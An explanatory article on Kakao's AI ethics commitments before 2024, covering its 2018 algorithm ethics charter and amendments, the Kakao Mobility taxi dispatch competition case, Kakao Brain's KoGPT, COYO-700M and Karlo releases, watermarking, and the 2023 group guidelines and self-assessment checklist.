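# Kakao's AI ethics commitments before its 2024 AI Safety Initiative

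## The 2018 Algorithm Ethics Charter and its three amendments

Kakao is a South Korean internet company, best known for the messenger KakaoTalk. Between 2018 and 2024 it also ran the Daum search engine, mail service and news pages, while its subsidiaries handled taxi-hailing (Kakao Mobility), banking (KakaoBank), payments (Kakao Pay), games, music and web comics. Algorithms make decisions for users in most of these businesses. They order search results, hide abusive comments under news articles, suggest gifts and comics, flag text messages that look like fraud, and choose which taxi driver to notify first about a waiting passenger. The subsidiaries have their own managers and sometimes large outside investors. For example, the American private equity firm TPG is the second-largest shareholder in Kakao Mobility, according to *카카오모빌리티 美 상장 갈등 결국 국제중재로* (류, 2026). A coordinating body, the CA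 Council, aligns the interests of the group's companies. *Founder's acquittal expected to accelerate Kakao's restructuring* (Lee, 2026) reports that Kakao plans to split by 1 February 2027 into Kakao AI, which will keep KakaoTalk, AI services, advertising and commerce, and Kakao X, which will oversee investments in the fintech and content affiliates.

On 31 January 2018 the parent company published an ethics charter for its algorithms, the Algorithm Ethics Charter. It was very short, five clauses of one sentence each. The Center for Research Ethics Information's *‘인공지능(AI) 윤리 가이드라인’의 중요성과 국가별 대응 현황*, a Korean survey of AI ethics guidelines, reproduces the original text. In English the clauses come to roughly this:

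1. Kakao keeps all its work on algorithms within the ethics of society, and through that work seeks the benefit and happiness of humanity.
2. Kakao is on guard against intentional social discrimination in the results of its algorithms.
3. Kakao collects, analyses and uses training data on the basis of social ethics.
4. Kakao manages its algorithms strictly, so that nobody can arbitrarily damage or influence them.
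5. For the sake of trust with its users, Kakao explains its algorithms in good faith, as far as this does not harm the company's competitiveness.

### What the five clauses promised

The first clause, the basic principle, uses "the ethics of our society" as its standard. Kakao did not tie this standard to a law, a human rights treaty or any other text that an outsider could check a product against. The third clause has the same weakness. An engineer deciding whether she could train a model on users' posts would learn from it only that she should act ethically, because it does not cover consent, copyright or how long to keep the data.

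The second clause contains the first of two important qualifications. Kakao undertook to guard against *intentional* (의도적인) discrimination. Read literally, this excludes unintentional discrimination, which is most of what worries people about biased algorithms. According to the Center's own survey, data about women, disabled people and ethnic minorities are harder to collect, so the training data can be skewed, and a personnel department that uses a model to screen CVs may then discriminate against applicants without meaning to.

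Kakao's English page, *AI Ethics*, words the same clause more strongly, committing the company to "ensure that algorithms shall not generate biased results". The Korean original commits Kakao only to being on guard against intentional discrimination. The translation may simply be loose, but it guarantees an outcome that no company with a search engine could honestly guarantee. The group-wide guidelines that Kakao adopted in 2023 include a discrimination principle without the word "intentional", which suggests that the company came to see the narrower wording as inadequate, or at least unnecessary.

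Clause four, on independence, also differs slightly between the Korean and English versions. The Korean version concerns arbitrary interference by anyone. In the English version, Kakao promises that its algorithms will not "be manipulated internally or externally", which more clearly includes manipulation by its own staff.

The second qualification is in clause five, and this one was kept in translation. Kakao owes users an explanation only "to the extent that it does not compromise corporate competitiveness". Kakao itself decides what would compromise its competitiveness, and the details an affected user would most want (what the system weighs, and how heavily) are often ones a competitor would want too. Limits of this kind were normal in Korea at the time. In November 2019 the Korea Communications Commission, the broadcasting and telecoms regulator, issued principles for AI-based services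 after consulting a number of companies, including Kakao. The Commission also asked for explanations only within the bounds of a company's legitimate interests. Unlike Kakao's clause, however, its principles said that where a service has harmed a user's basic rights, the provider should be able to explain the main factors behind the prediction, recommendation or decision. The Commission also asked providers to try to minimise discriminatory elements at every stage of development and use, and did not limit this to intentional discrimination.

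### Three additions

Kakao amended the charter three times between 2019 and 2022. Each amendment added a clause, bringing the total to eight, according to the company's annual technology ethics report, *2024 카카오 그룹 기술윤리 보고서* (2024).

The first amendment, in August 2019, added a clause on inclusion. Kakao's English version commits the company to "ensure that algorithm-based technology and service embrace our society". This is the vaguest of the charter's eight clauses. It does not mention specific measures such as screen readers for blind users or simpler menus for the elderly, though Kakao has since worked on such things. Kakao does not link the amendment to a particular event and describes all three amendments only as adjustments to changing technology.

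In July 2020, Kakao added a clause on children and young people. Under it, Kakao gives priority to keeping them from "inappropriate information and threat", starting when algorithms are developed and services are designed. The same month, Kakao added an article against sexual crimes targeting children and adolescents to its operating policy, according to a press release on its social responsibilities (Kakao, 2021). The release does not connect the two changes, but given the shared date, they were probably part of the same effort. Mentioning the design stage gives the clause some practical content, because developers can see when they have to start thinking about the problem.

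The background to the third amendment is much better documented. Since October 2014 Kakao has had a Privacy Advisory Committee of outside experts, which advised on the company's first transparency report in 2015. The third committee took office on 10 May 2022 under Kim Il-hwan, a law professor at Sungkyunkwan University. Its members included lawyers from two large firms and professors of law, information security and business. Lee reported in *Kakao Launches 3rd Privacy Advisory Committee and Revises Algorithm Ethics Charter* that the committee's first act was to add a privacy clause to the charter. Kakao promised its "best efforts" to protect users' privacy throughout the design and operation of services that use algorithms. It also said it planned preventive measures, inspections and assessments of how its services affect personal information. This is the only one of the three amendments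 for which Kakao named outside experts and announced follow-up work at the same time.

None of the amendments reworked the original five clauses, so the two qualifications stayed where they were.

### Training, enforcement and outside opinion

It is hard to establish what Kakao did with its principles after publishing them. The clearest early step was the training in AI algorithm ethics that it organised for all employees in 2021. Kakao (2022) mentions this training in one sentence of a press release, without giving its content, its length or how many people finished it. The training probably acquainted staff with the charter, but Kakao offers no example of a product that changed as a result.

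The charter's eight clauses also assigned no officer or committee to enforce it, and included no complaints channel or consequence for a breach. Kakao filled part of this gap on 25 July 2022, almost four and a half years after publishing the charter, by announcing the Technology Ethics Committee (called the "Tech for Good Committee" in its English releases). The committee was to check whether services across the group complied with the company's AI ethics rules, assess risks and make algorithms more transparent. The head of Kakao's technology division chaired it, and the members the company named all came from within the group, mostly chief technology officers of subsidiaries. The Privacy Advisory Committee included outsiders, but it had only an advisory role and covered only privacy.

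Outside assessment adds little. Ranking Digital Rights, a research project that scores technology companies on what they disclose about free expression and privacy, placed Kakao sixth of 12 internet and mobile companies in its *2018 Corporate Accountability Index* (2018), with a score of 49%. The research period ended on 12 January 2018, nineteen days before Kakao published the charter, so the score is a baseline and not evidence for or against the charter. Kakao scored 35% on governance, and the researchers found little disclosure about whether it assessed the human rights risks of its business.

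The Center for Research Ethics Information describes the charter approvingly and does not examine whether Kakao kept to it. A few lines below the Korean text, its summary lists a ban on social discrimination and a duty to explain among the charter's themes. The summary omits both qualifications, and Kakao's English page omits one of them, which suggests that people remember the charter as stronger than it is.

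In 2022 and again in 2024, Kakao called itself the first Korean company to publish an algorithm ethics charter, and the Center also describes the charter as a first for the Korean industry. The Center compares Kakao with Samsung Electronics, which joined the international consortium Partnership on AI in 2018, and Naver, the country's largest search engine, which applied a "privacy by design" rule to its services. Neither is a published set of principles for algorithms. This comparison supports Kakao's claim, though the Center may have taken the claim from Kakao's own announcement. The English wording of the 2021 press release makes a broader claim, "the first of its kind", with no mention of Korea. The Center compared only Korean companies, so its survey can't be used to test that claim.

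### The taxi dispatch case

A dispute over Kakao Mobility's taxis better illustrates what the charter could and could not do. The Kakao T app handles general calls, which any medium-sized taxi can take and which carry no fee for the passenger, and Blue calls, which have a fee of up to 3,000 won and go only to taxis in the company's franchise, Kakao T Blue. Franchise drivers can take both kinds, so they compete for general calls with drivers whose only tie to the company is its app.

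In Kakao's 2024 report, Kakao Mobility describes the old method for assigning general calls. The system first looked for a nearby driver who met the conditions of an "AI recommendation", which weighed several factors, including the driver's acceptance rate (the share of offered rides the driver had taken). If it found one, that driver got the first offer. Later offers went out in order of estimated arrival time. For example, if one taxi was two minutes away and another five, and only the farther driver met the conditions, the nearer driver would get an offer only if the farther one refused. Kakao Mobility argues that this shortens the search, because an offer to a driver who tends to refuse wastes the passenger's time.

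Taxi organisations complained that the app passed over nearby ordinary taxis and called franchise taxis from farther away, according to Asia Economy's *Fair Trade Commission Begins Sanctions on 'Call Steering'*. The Korea Fair Trade Commission, the competition regulator, inspected the company's headquarters, and on 14 February 2023 it announced a fine of 25.7 billion won and ordered the company to change the algorithm. The fine had risen to 27.1 billion won (about 19 million euros) by the time the company went to court.

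In a paper for the OECD, *Monopolisation, Moat Building and Entrenchment Strategies* (2024), the commission alleged that from the launch of the franchise in March 2019 the algorithm gave franchise drivers priority on general calls and spared them unprofitable rides of under one kilometre. Between May 2019 and July 2021, franchise drivers took 35 to 321 more rides a month than other drivers, and their monthly income was 1.04 to 2.21 times as high, which gave other drivers a reason to join. Kakao T Blue's share of all franchise taxis rose from 14.2% in 2019 to 73.7% in 2021, while the app's share of general calls rose from 92.99% to 94.46%. In the commission's view, Kakao Mobility had used its dominance in general calls to capture the franchise taxi market. It ordered the company to remove discriminatory elements from dispatch and to calculate the acceptance rate fairly wherever it used that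 rate to match drivers with passengers.

The acceptance rate was central to the dispute, according to Asia Economy's *'Secret Preferential Treatment for Own Employees' at Kakao Mobility*. A rule based on this rate can favour one group of drivers even though it applies to everyone, if that group receives offers on terms that make a high rate much easier to keep. The commission held that the company had deliberately designed the method this way.

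On the day of the announcement, Choi reported in *Kakao Mobility Faces 'Heavy Fine' Blow, Takes Strong Administrative Lawsuit Stance* that Kakao Mobility had replied that the purpose was passenger convenience and the commission had disregarded it. The company sued in July 2023 to overturn the fine and the order.

The Seoul High Court annulled all the penalties against Kakao Mobility, as MLex's *Kakao Mobility defeats self-preferencing allegations in appellate court ruling* reported. The fullest account of the grounds is Kim & Chang's *South Korea*, a sponsored article by the company's law firm, so some caution is in order. According to the article, the court held that franchise and other taxis worked under fundamentally different terms, so treating them differently was not discrimination. It also found that the commission had not clearly specified what disadvantage the other drivers suffered.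 The court rejected the figures on lost rides and income as evidence of harm to competition because they reflected variables unrelated to the company's conduct.

The commission lost because its legal comparison of the two groups and its proof of harm failed, so the court did not need to find that the algorithm treated both groups alike. Competition law still applies to algorithms after the ruling. In December 2022 the same court had sided with the commission against Naver, which had pushed products from its own marketplace up its shopping search results, according to another of the commission's OECD papers, *Algorithmic competition* (2023). Naver appealed. The taxi case has also gone to the Supreme Court, where it was still pending on 29 November 2026, according to 조 (2026), in *과징금 취소돼도 남는 청구서⋯소송 수년, 비용ㆍ낙인은 기업 몫*.

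A second case against Kakao Mobility concerns access to the platform more than how an algorithm ranks drivers. In October 2024 the commission announced a fine of 72.4 billion won, saying the company had demanded trade secrets from rival taxi franchises and blocked app calls to the drivers of those that refused. Asia Economy's *'Call Blocking' Abuse* reported that the commission also referred the company to prosecutors. That December it set the fine at 15.1 billion won. The company's challenge is before the Seoul High Court. In a criminal trial, the defence argued in June 2026 that even a monopolist cannot be forced to share the source of its competitiveness, as 이데일리's *'콜 차단 의혹' 카카오모빌리티 "거래상 지위 남용 조건 충족 안 해* (2026) reported.

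From 2024 Kakao Mobility phased in a new dispatch system that first offers each ride to two drivers at once, the one the AI recommends and the one with the shortest estimated arrival time. If neither accepts, the system offers the ride to other drivers in order of estimated arrival time. The company attributes the change to persistent requests from taxi operators' associations.

### Which clauses applied

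It is doubtful that the charter bound Kakao Mobility during the years in dispute. Its clauses refer to "Kakao" and do not mention subsidiaries. Kakao Mobility says it adopted the charter as its own principles only in 2024, five years after the franchise began and a year after the fine. The company was familiar with its parent's rules before then, because its chief technology officer had sat on the group's Technology Ethics Committee since July 2022.

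If the charter did apply, the obvious clause seems to be the second, on discrimination, and the commission did allege intent. But "social discrimination" normally suggests sex, disability or origin, and taxi drivers outside a franchise are not such a group. The English promise about "biased results" would easily cover them, but the Korean one probably does not. The High Court's ruling does not quite settle this either, since an ethics charter can require more than competition law.

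The independence clause on Kakao's English page rules out internal manipulation, which is close to the commission's accusation that the company had "secretly manipulated dispatch algorithms". The Korean clause, though, seems to be aimed at tampering. A dispatch rule that management chose for business reasons is itself the algorithm, so it is hard to describe as arbitrary interference with the algorithm. If that reading is right, the charter had no clause against a company designing a system to favour itself, which was the most serious accusation anyone made about Kakao's algorithms in these years.

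Clause five applies most directly to explanation. By April 2022, Kakao Mobility had put a page on its website describing how its AI dispatch worked, which the company said was the first in the industry, according to Asia Economy's *Fair Trade Commission Begins Sanctions on Kakao Mobility Over 'Call Steering Suspicion'*. The page is the kind of explanation clause five asks for, but it came three years after the franchise began, when the regulator was already investigating. The clause sets no deadline for providing an explanation.

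Pressure to change Kakao Mobility's dispatch method came from drivers and the regulator, and the company does not cite the charter as a reason for the change. Neither the commission's two OECD papers nor Kim & Chang's account of the judgment mentions the charter. For 2025, Kakao Mobility planned to send each driver a report on their calls to reduce what it called an imbalance of information.

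## Kakao Brain's models: KoGPT and Karlo

Kakao set up Kakao Brain as its AI research subsidiary in 2017 because it expected AI to become its next source of growth, according to The Korea Times' *Kakao to release generative AI models* (2023). Outsiders can examine Kakao Brain's work more easily than Kakao Mobility's because it published much of what it made. In 2021 it released the code and weights of a Korean language model, KoGPT. Anyone who has the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, can run the model. In 2022 it did the same for an image generator, Karlo, and released COYO-700M, the collection of captioned web images that supplied most of Karlo's training data.

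### KoGPT

Kim Ildu, Kakao Brain's chief executive, presented KoGPT at Kakao's developer conference on 16 November 2021. It was a Korean version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters, trained on 200 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of Korean text, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Brain Unveils Korean Super Large AI Language Model 'KoGPT'* (2021).

KoGPT writes by predicting the next token. It reads up to 2,048 tokens, assigns a probability to each of the 64,512 tokens in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *KakaoBrain project KoGPT*, Kakao Brain's model card (the document a developer publishes to describe a model's data, uses and limits), gives an example. The prompt is half a sentence about an "intelligence" that thinks and acts like a human, and the problems humanity has not yet solved. KoGPT completed the sentence with a prediction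 that humanity would find the answers, then turned to how much today's children need training in thinking. The result is fluent, but nothing in the procedure checks whether a sentence is true or decent.

Kakao Brain says on the card that it trained KoGPT on the "ryan dataset", which contains profanity, lewd and political material, and other harsh language. In the Korean text, it says more directly than in the English that it had not processed the data to deal with any of this. A model that learns to predict such text also learns to produce it, so Kakao Brain warns that KoGPT "can generate socially unacceptable texts" and that it is hard to know in advance which prompts will cause this. It also reports worse results on dialects and foreign languages that are rare in the data.

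There can be good reasons to leave abusive text in the training data. Word filters also delete harmless text, such as a news report about an insult, and a model trained without abusive text may be poor at detecting it, which would matter to Kakao because it hides abusive comments on news articles. But Kakao Brain does not state on the card why it left the abuse in, where the text came from, or whether it included personal information. The card's source file contains an invitation to email the company any unacceptable output together with the prompt, but Kakao Brain marked those lines as a comment, so they don't appear on the published page.

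Kakao Brain released KoGPT's code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use, and its weights under a Creative Commons licence (CC BY-NC-ND 4.0), which prohibits commercial use and the sharing of altered versions. Neither licence prohibits harmful uses as such, so someone who used KoGPT to generate abuse non-commercially would not have broken the terms. Kakao (2022) announced that from 12 October 2022 developers could also send Korean text to the model through an API for tasks such as judging sentiment, summarising and answering questions.

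Kakao Brain publicly corrected one of its performance claims. A copy of the original documentation, Kakao Brain's *KoGPT (Korean Generative Pre-trained Transformer)*, still has the old table, in which KoGPT scored 95.7% at classifying film reviews, against 93.0% for HyperCLOVA, a much larger model from Naver. Kakao Brain had fine-tuned KoGPT, which adjusts the model's own weights, while the HyperCLOVA figure came from p-tuning, a lighter method that trains only an addition to the prompt. After a complaint, Kakao Brain deleted the table and left a note on the model card explaining that the comparison was hard to call fair.

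### COYO-700M

Kakao Brain documented the data behind Karlo far better than the data behind KoGPT. The company started with about 10 billion pairs of images and alt text, the descriptions that web pages include for blind users' screen readers. The pairs came from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and dated from October 2020 to August 2021. Filtering left 747 million pairs, all with English text. The published dataset contains the text and the web address of each image, but not the images.

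Kakao Brain's *Dataset Card for COYO-700M* lists the dataset's filters. The company ran two pornography detectors on the images and dropped any image that scored above 0.5 on either. It dropped texts that contained words from three lists of obscene terms. It also removed very small images, very short texts and phrases that appeared more than ten times. None of the filters on the card targets violence or hateful imagery. No person reviewed the results, and Kakao Brain warns that the remaining images may include "strongly discomforting and disturbing content". Minwoo Byeon (2022), one of the dataset's creators, also told Kakao's developer conference in *초거대모델 학습을 위한 이미지-텍스트 데이터셋* that unsuitable data could not be removed completely and might remain.

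Kakao Brain kept images of people in the data, but it ran a face detector on every image and published the number of faces so that users could choose images without any and develop a "privacy-preserving generative model". The card's section on personal and sensitive information covers disturbing images but does not mention names in captions or private photographs. Under each of the headings for social impact, biases and other limitations, Kakao Brain wrote the same sentence, promising to describe them in a paper "to be released soon".

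Kakao Brain recommended COYO-700M for research only and advised against building commercial products on it without further cleaning. The dataset's CC BY 4.0 licence nevertheless allows commercial use, although each image and text keeps its owner's licence. The company also made users fully responsible for any problems caused by inappropriate data.

### Karlo

Kakao Brain released Karlo 1.0 on 1 December 2022, according to Choi's *Kakao Brain Unveils AI Artist 'Karlo 1.0' Model*. Kakao Brain trained the model on 115 million image-text pairs, about 100 million from COYO-700M and the rest from two other public collections, according to its code repository, *Karlo-v1.0.alpha on COYO-100M and CC15M*.

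Karlo follows unCLIP, the method behind OpenAI's DALL-E 2, and makes an image in three stages. First, the prior, which has 1 billion parameters, turns the user's description into a numerical summary of a matching picture. A decoder with 900 million parameters then removes random noise over 25 or 50 steps to produce a picture 64 pixels high that fits the summary. Finally, two networks, each with 700 million parameters, enlarge the picture to 256 pixels in seven more steps. Kakao Brain trained these parts but relied on CLIP, an OpenAI model, to process the text and relate it to images. CLIP was trained on 400 million image-text pairs that Kakao Brain did not collect and does not describe.

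Karlo's licence, CreativeML Open RAIL-M, permits commercial use but prohibits certain uses. Kakao Brain's demonstration page, *Karlo*, summarises these as a ban on sharing content that breaks the law, harms a person, spreads misinformation, targets vulnerable groups or discloses personal information to do harm. Kakao Brain took the licence from Stable Diffusion, another image generator, so the list does not reflect an assessment of Karlo itself. The company also "highly recommended" that users add a program to check the finished images, and disclaimed responsibility for how users used those images.

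On the same page, Kakao Brain warns that Karlo may produce images that reinforce social biases, as well as realistic faces, pornography and violence. It refers readers to its model card, *Karlo v1 alpha*, for more information, but the card covers architecture, training data and image quality and does not discuss any of these risks.

The permission for commercial use is hard to reconcile with Kakao Brain's advice on COYO-700M. The company called the 100 million pairs it chose for Karlo a "high-quality" and "filtered" subset but listed no extra check for harmful content. In his talk, Byeon gave an example of a rule for selecting image-generation data. It set minimums for image size and attractiveness and excluded images likely to carry a stock photo agency's watermark, but it did not exclude faces or tighten the pornography filter. If Kakao Brain used a similar rule for Karlo, the selection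 improved how the images looked but did little to make them safer.

### The models and the charter

Like Kakao Mobility, Kakao Brain may have fallen outside the charter, but the charter is still a fair standard for judging models that Kakao offered to developers on its own site.

COYO-700M comes closest to meeting the charter's loosely worded clause on training data. Kakao Brain named its source, listed its filters and admitted that they were imperfect. It also published each image's pornography scores, so anyone who thinks 0.5 is too lenient can apply a stricter limit. For KoGPT, it disclosed little about the data beyond its decision not to filter it. That decision is hard to reconcile with the charter's promise to protect children from the development stage onwards. Kakao Brain did not discuss, for either collection, whether the people who wrote the texts or appeared in the pictures had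 agreed to this use.

The documentation is thinnest on discrimination. Kakao Brain's published figures for KoGPT measure accuracy on language tasks, and those for Karlo measure how realistic the images are and how well they fit the description, but none measure bias. One could expect some bias. Karlo, for example, learned from English captions and may depict American weddings better than Korean ones. Kakao Brain's warning about social biases is compatible with the charter's Korean clause on intentional discrimination, but not with the stronger promise on Kakao's English page.

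Kakao Brain explained its models much more fully than the charter required. It published weights, code and the size of every component, so it made little use of the exception for competitiveness. That exception may cover the missing description of KoGPT's training text, though Kakao Brain does not invoke it. Most of the published material is useful only to engineers. A user who wanted to know why Karlo drew a nurse as a woman would learn from the demonstration page that biases exist, but not where they come from.

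### Later rules and the watermark

Kakao set stricter rules for Karlo when it ran on Kakao's servers. The *Content guide* allowed developers who used the Karlo API to create and share only images suitable for all ages, and required them to keep a visible Karlo watermark on the images. The *Karlo Operating Policy* barred them from entering anyone's personal information, including their own. Kakao did not guarantee that the images were original or free of other people's rights. It could monitor what developers made and enforce its rules by suspending them immediately, but it cannot cut off someone who runs a downloaded copy of the model.

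On 22 February 2024 Kakao upgraded the API to version 2.1, which could make images of up to 1,280 pixels a side, twice the previous limit, according to Kakao's *REST API* documentation. About three weeks later, ahead of the general election, The Asia Business Daily reported that Kakao had built an invisible watermark into Karlo AI Profile, a function in a KakaoTalk channel, and planned to add it within the month to Karlo.ai, a web tool for expert users. The watermark stays intact even if users edit the image, according to the article, *Kakao Introduces Watermark on AI-Generated Images Ahead of General Election*. Kakao also began connecting users who reported false content to the Central Election Commission. It devoted a 2024 issue of its magazine *Tech Ethics* to Karlo, and its technology ethics report for that year lists the issue with the keywords "deepfake" and "watermark".

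An invisible watermark is a pattern in an image that people cannot see but a matching program can detect. A platform or election official with the detector could use it to confirm that a suspicious picture of a candidate came from Karlo. The watermark does not stop anyone from making the picture. It also does little for a person whose face appears in a sexual deepfake, because the humiliation does not depend on viewers believing the image is real. A missing watermark does not prove that a picture is real, since another company's generator could have made it. It is hard to judge how well Kakao's watermark survives editing without knowing which edits the company tried and how often detection failed.

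The visible watermark on API images is easier to defeat, because a user can crop it out or paint over it. *In Transparency We Trust?* (Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh, 2024), a report for the Mozilla Foundation, rated visible labels poorly because bad actors can easily get around them and because a label may not prevent or repair the harm.

The biggest gap arose because Kakao Brain had published Karlo's weights in December 2022, fifteen months before Kakao added the invisible watermark to its services. The published instructions for running Karlo include no watermarking step, so anyone with a copy from that release could go on making unmarked images, though smaller ones than version 2.1 produced. The main protections for those copies were the licence and whatever image checker the user chose to install.

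### The merger into DK Techin

By April 2024 Kakao Brain had reportedly finished KoGPT 2.0, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Reviews Merger with AI Development Subsidiary KakaoBrain*. Kakao's chief executive, Shina Chung, would not give a release date and said that Kakao would focus on services because so many models were already on the market.

On 2 May Kakao's board approved the transfer of Kakao Brain's language and image model businesses to Kakao. Kakao Brain's staff were to keep improving the existing models and develop small language models for everyday services, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao and Kakao Brain Merge Organizations to Accelerate AI Development*. The team moved in June, and Karlo's privacy policy of 3 June names Kakao as the provider (Kakao, 2024). Kakao Brain kept only its medical imaging business, according to Maeil Business Newspaper's *Kakao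 to absorb AI subsidiary Kakao Brain*.

On 23 August DK Techin, an IT services affiliate, announced that it would absorb what was left of Kakao Brain on 1 October. Kakao Brain announced the same day that it would spin off its healthcare business as a new company, CXR Lab. The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Accelerates 'Downsizing'... Merger of DK Techin and Kakao Brain* cites regulatory filings for these details. Lee (2024), in *Kakao to merge dk techin and Kakao Brain*, describes DK Techin as merging into Kakao Brain, but Kakao's 2024 report confirms that DK Techin was the surviving company. DK Techin joined the group's technology ethics body, where Kakao Brain had held a seat, although Kakao had taken over the models.

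Kakao has since discontinued the Karlo API and replaced both KoGPT and Karlo with its Kanana models. These belong to an AI brand that Kakao unveiled on 22 October 2024, according to Design Compass' *Kanana* (2024). In May 2026 Kakao (2026) announced that from the second half of the year it would mark the output of Kanana's image and video models with SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind.

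## The 2023 group guidelines and the checks built on them

Kakao had written the charter for itself, but its next set of principles covered the whole group. They came from the Technology Ethics Committee, which Kakao launched in July 2022 while the competition regulator was still investigating the taxi app. The committee included eight companies: Kakao, Kakao Games, Kakao Mobility, KakaoBank, Kakao Brain, Kakao Enterprise (cloud computing and AI for businesses), Kakao Entertainment and Kakao Pay. According to Kakao's announcement, each company was to set up its own technology ethics unit. A new Human Rights and Tech Ethics Team at the parent company supported the committee.

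The committee was supposed to check compliance and assess risks, but in practice it seems to have been closer to a discussion group. Kakao's 2024 technology ethics report calls it a "consensus organisation", where the companies told each other how their own ethics work was going and agreed on a general direction. Kakao was introducing the committee's successor at the time, so it had a reason to stress how the two differed. Still, the report does not describe the committee as having any power to stop a product or make a subsidiary change one.

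A second body at the parent company, the AI Policy Support Task Force, worked more closely with product teams. From April 2023 it met every two weeks, answered teams' requests for review and sent them checklists in advance, according to Kakao's 2023 ESG report (an annual account of environmental, social and governance matters). That August, 397 employees took part in an online quiz on human rights and technology ethics. Kakao says about 39.6% of them showed improved awareness, though some of the others may have known the answers already.

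### The nine principles

In March 2023 the committee adopted the Guidelines for Responsible AI. The table summarises the nine principles as they appear in Kakao's 2024 report. Kakao says its revision that year added a tenth principle and sorted the ten into tiers, so the first nine have probably changed little, if at all.

| Principle | What Kakao undertakes | Closest charter clause |
|---|---|---|
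| 1. Social ethics | To keep all AI work within society's ethics and seek the benefit and happiness of humanity | Basic principle |
| 2. Inclusiveness | To pursue equal use of its AI by everyone, regardless of age or disability | Inclusion |
| 3. Human rights | To respect human rights throughout development and use, and to prepare for cases where AI leaves stakeholders' rights unprotected | None |
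| 4. Non-discrimination and non-bias | To guard against discrimination, or biased decisions, based on sex, race, origin, religion and the like | Discrimination |
| 5. Transparency | To keep telling users what AI does in a service, why, and with what risks, as far as this does not harm competitiveness | Explanation |
| 6. Security, safety and independence | To defend systems and data against attack, prepare for malfunctions and keep AI free of outside or inside interference | Independence, in part |
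| 7. Privacy | To protect users' privacy throughout development and use, with procedures that follow the law | Privacy |
| 8. User protection | To build in the protections that laws and norms require, and to keep checking that they work | None |
| 9. Vigilance against side effects | To accept that AI is imperfect, prepare for social results its designers did not intend and consult experts where necessary | None |

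The clearest improvement is in the fourth principle, which drops the word "intentional" and so also covers accidental bias. The principle is still only a promise to watch for bias, so a biased result would not automatically break it.

The ninth principle is unusually frank for a corporate document. It requires Kakao to prepare for the kind of risk that Kakao Brain warned about with KoGPT, but lets Kakao decide when it needs outside experts.

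Three of the principles (on security, privacy and user protection) refer to legal requirements. Outsiders can check a product against these requirements, though Kakao had to meet them anyway. The charter contained nothing that outsiders could check a product against.

The transparency principle is broader than the old clause on explanation, because users should now be told about an AI system's purpose and risks as well as how it works. But Kakao kept the exception for competitiveness and added nothing like the regulator's 2019 provision on decisions that harm a user's basic rights.

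The committee adopted the new guidelines only weeks after the fine against Kakao Mobility. The principles on discrimination and independence would probably help the taxi drivers no more than the charter's clauses. The human rights principle may help them most, since it protects "stakeholders" and not only users, but they would have to show that a right was at stake. None of the nine principles plainly forbids a company from designing a system that favours its own business.

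Two of the charter's clauses, including the one on training data, have no successor in the guidelines. No principle covers how Kakao collects training data, although Kakao's ESG report says that the guidelines emphasise ethical data collection and training, and Asia Economy's *Kakao Publishes First Technology Ethics Report* (2023) repeated this. The sixth principle mentions data only as something to defend from attack, and the seventh covers only personal information. The guidelines do not mention copyright.

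The guidelines also omit the charter's clause on children and young people. They mention age only under inclusiveness, which is about letting everyone use the technology, while protecting children sometimes requires keeping them from using it. The general principle on user protection may cover children and young people, but it does not give them the priority that the charter did.

The charter remained in use, so the two clauses did not disappear altogether. In 2024 Kakao Mobility and DK Techin adopted both the charter and the guidelines, Kakao Healthcare adopted the charter, and Kakao Pay based its policy on the guidelines. KakaoBank had written its own five AI principles in September 2023. In 2025 Kakao addressed children separately in a Digital Child and Youth Protection Checklist, which draws on a UNICEF method for assessing effects on children's rights, according to Kakao (2025). Digital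 Today's *Kakao publishes 2025 technology ethics report* (2025) reports that the checklist also reflects the Korea Communications Commission's standards for youth protection officers.

### From principles to questions

An instruction to respect human rights gives a developer little practical guidance, so Kakao set up a task force of planners, developers and service staff to turn the nine principles into questions. The task force worked for several months, tested a draft inside the company to see whether the questions were valid and practical, and revised it after feedback. The result, in November 2023, was the self-assessment tool, a list of 63 questions.

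The tool sorts the questions by stage in the life of an AI system, from planning to operation, so a team can see what to check at each point. It also links each question to the principles, so the team can use the same answers to see which principles it has dealt with. This improves on the charter because the team learns when to think about a problem as well as what the problem is.

Getting people to use the completed tool required a body that could set rules for the whole group. In April 2024 Kakao replaced the committee with the Group Technology Ethics Subcommittee, which sits under the ESG committee of the CA Council. Kakao calls the new body a "control tower". It can set common policy, and it is supposed to examine risks before they cause harm. The companies' heads of technology ethics meet once a month to decide on policy, and working-level managers hold a separate monthly meeting to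 turn the decisions into practical steps.

Membership rose from eight companies to ten when Kakao Style and Kakao Healthcare joined, and DK Techin replaced Kakao Brain after their merger. Lee Sang-ho, a leader at Kanana X, the unit in charge of Kakao's AI services, became the chair. He presumably knows the technology well, but his unit also has the most to gain from releasing it quickly. Kakao mentions no members from outside the group.

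In June 2024 the subcommittee agreed on the core checklist, a version of the tool revised to work for every service in the group. Kakao's timeline of its policies dates the checklist to September, perhaps because companies began using it then. The checklist has four stages: planning and design, data collection and processing, model development, and operation and monitoring. It covers seven topics that Kakao considered essential. Kakao's *AI ethical principles and AI risk management framework* names two of them, bias and transparency. The second stage again addresses training data, which the principles had dropped. Kakao now also cites the National Human Rights Commission's tool for assessing AI's effects on human rights as one of the checklist's main references.

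### One chatbot, step by step

Suppose one of the ten companies builds a chatbot to help teenagers with homework. The chatbot and the questions are imaginary, but the stages and the order of approvals are Kakao's.

The company's technology or AI lead fills in the checklist. For planning and design, she records who will use the chatbot and what could go wrong, such as the chatbot confidently stating false facts. For data collection, she notes where the training texts came from and whether they contain personal information. For model development, she reports whether the chatbot helps pupils who write in dialect as well as it helps other pupils. For operation, she names the people who will read complaints and explains how they can switch off a feature that causes problems.

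The company's lawyers then review the list, the chief executive signs it, and the company submits it to the subcommittee, which stores it. The same rule applies when the company updates the chatbot, though Kakao does not specify how large a change counts as an update.

The signature is probably the most useful part of the procedure. A chief executive who has signed the list cannot easily claim later that nobody mentioned the risk. But the chief executive also wants the product released, and the last step Kakao describes is storage, not approval. Kakao says that companies must "pass" the checklist but does not say what answer would fail. If the lead wrote that the chatbot did somewhat worse with dialects, it is unclear whether anyone would have to fix the problem.

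Kakao does not report that anyone outside the group checks the answers, that the subcommittee has ever sent a list back, or that the checklist has delayed or stopped a release. The checklist may still have an effect, because a developer could notice a problem while filling it in and fix it without outsiders ever hearing of it. Kakao concedes that the checklist cannot guarantee to block every risk.

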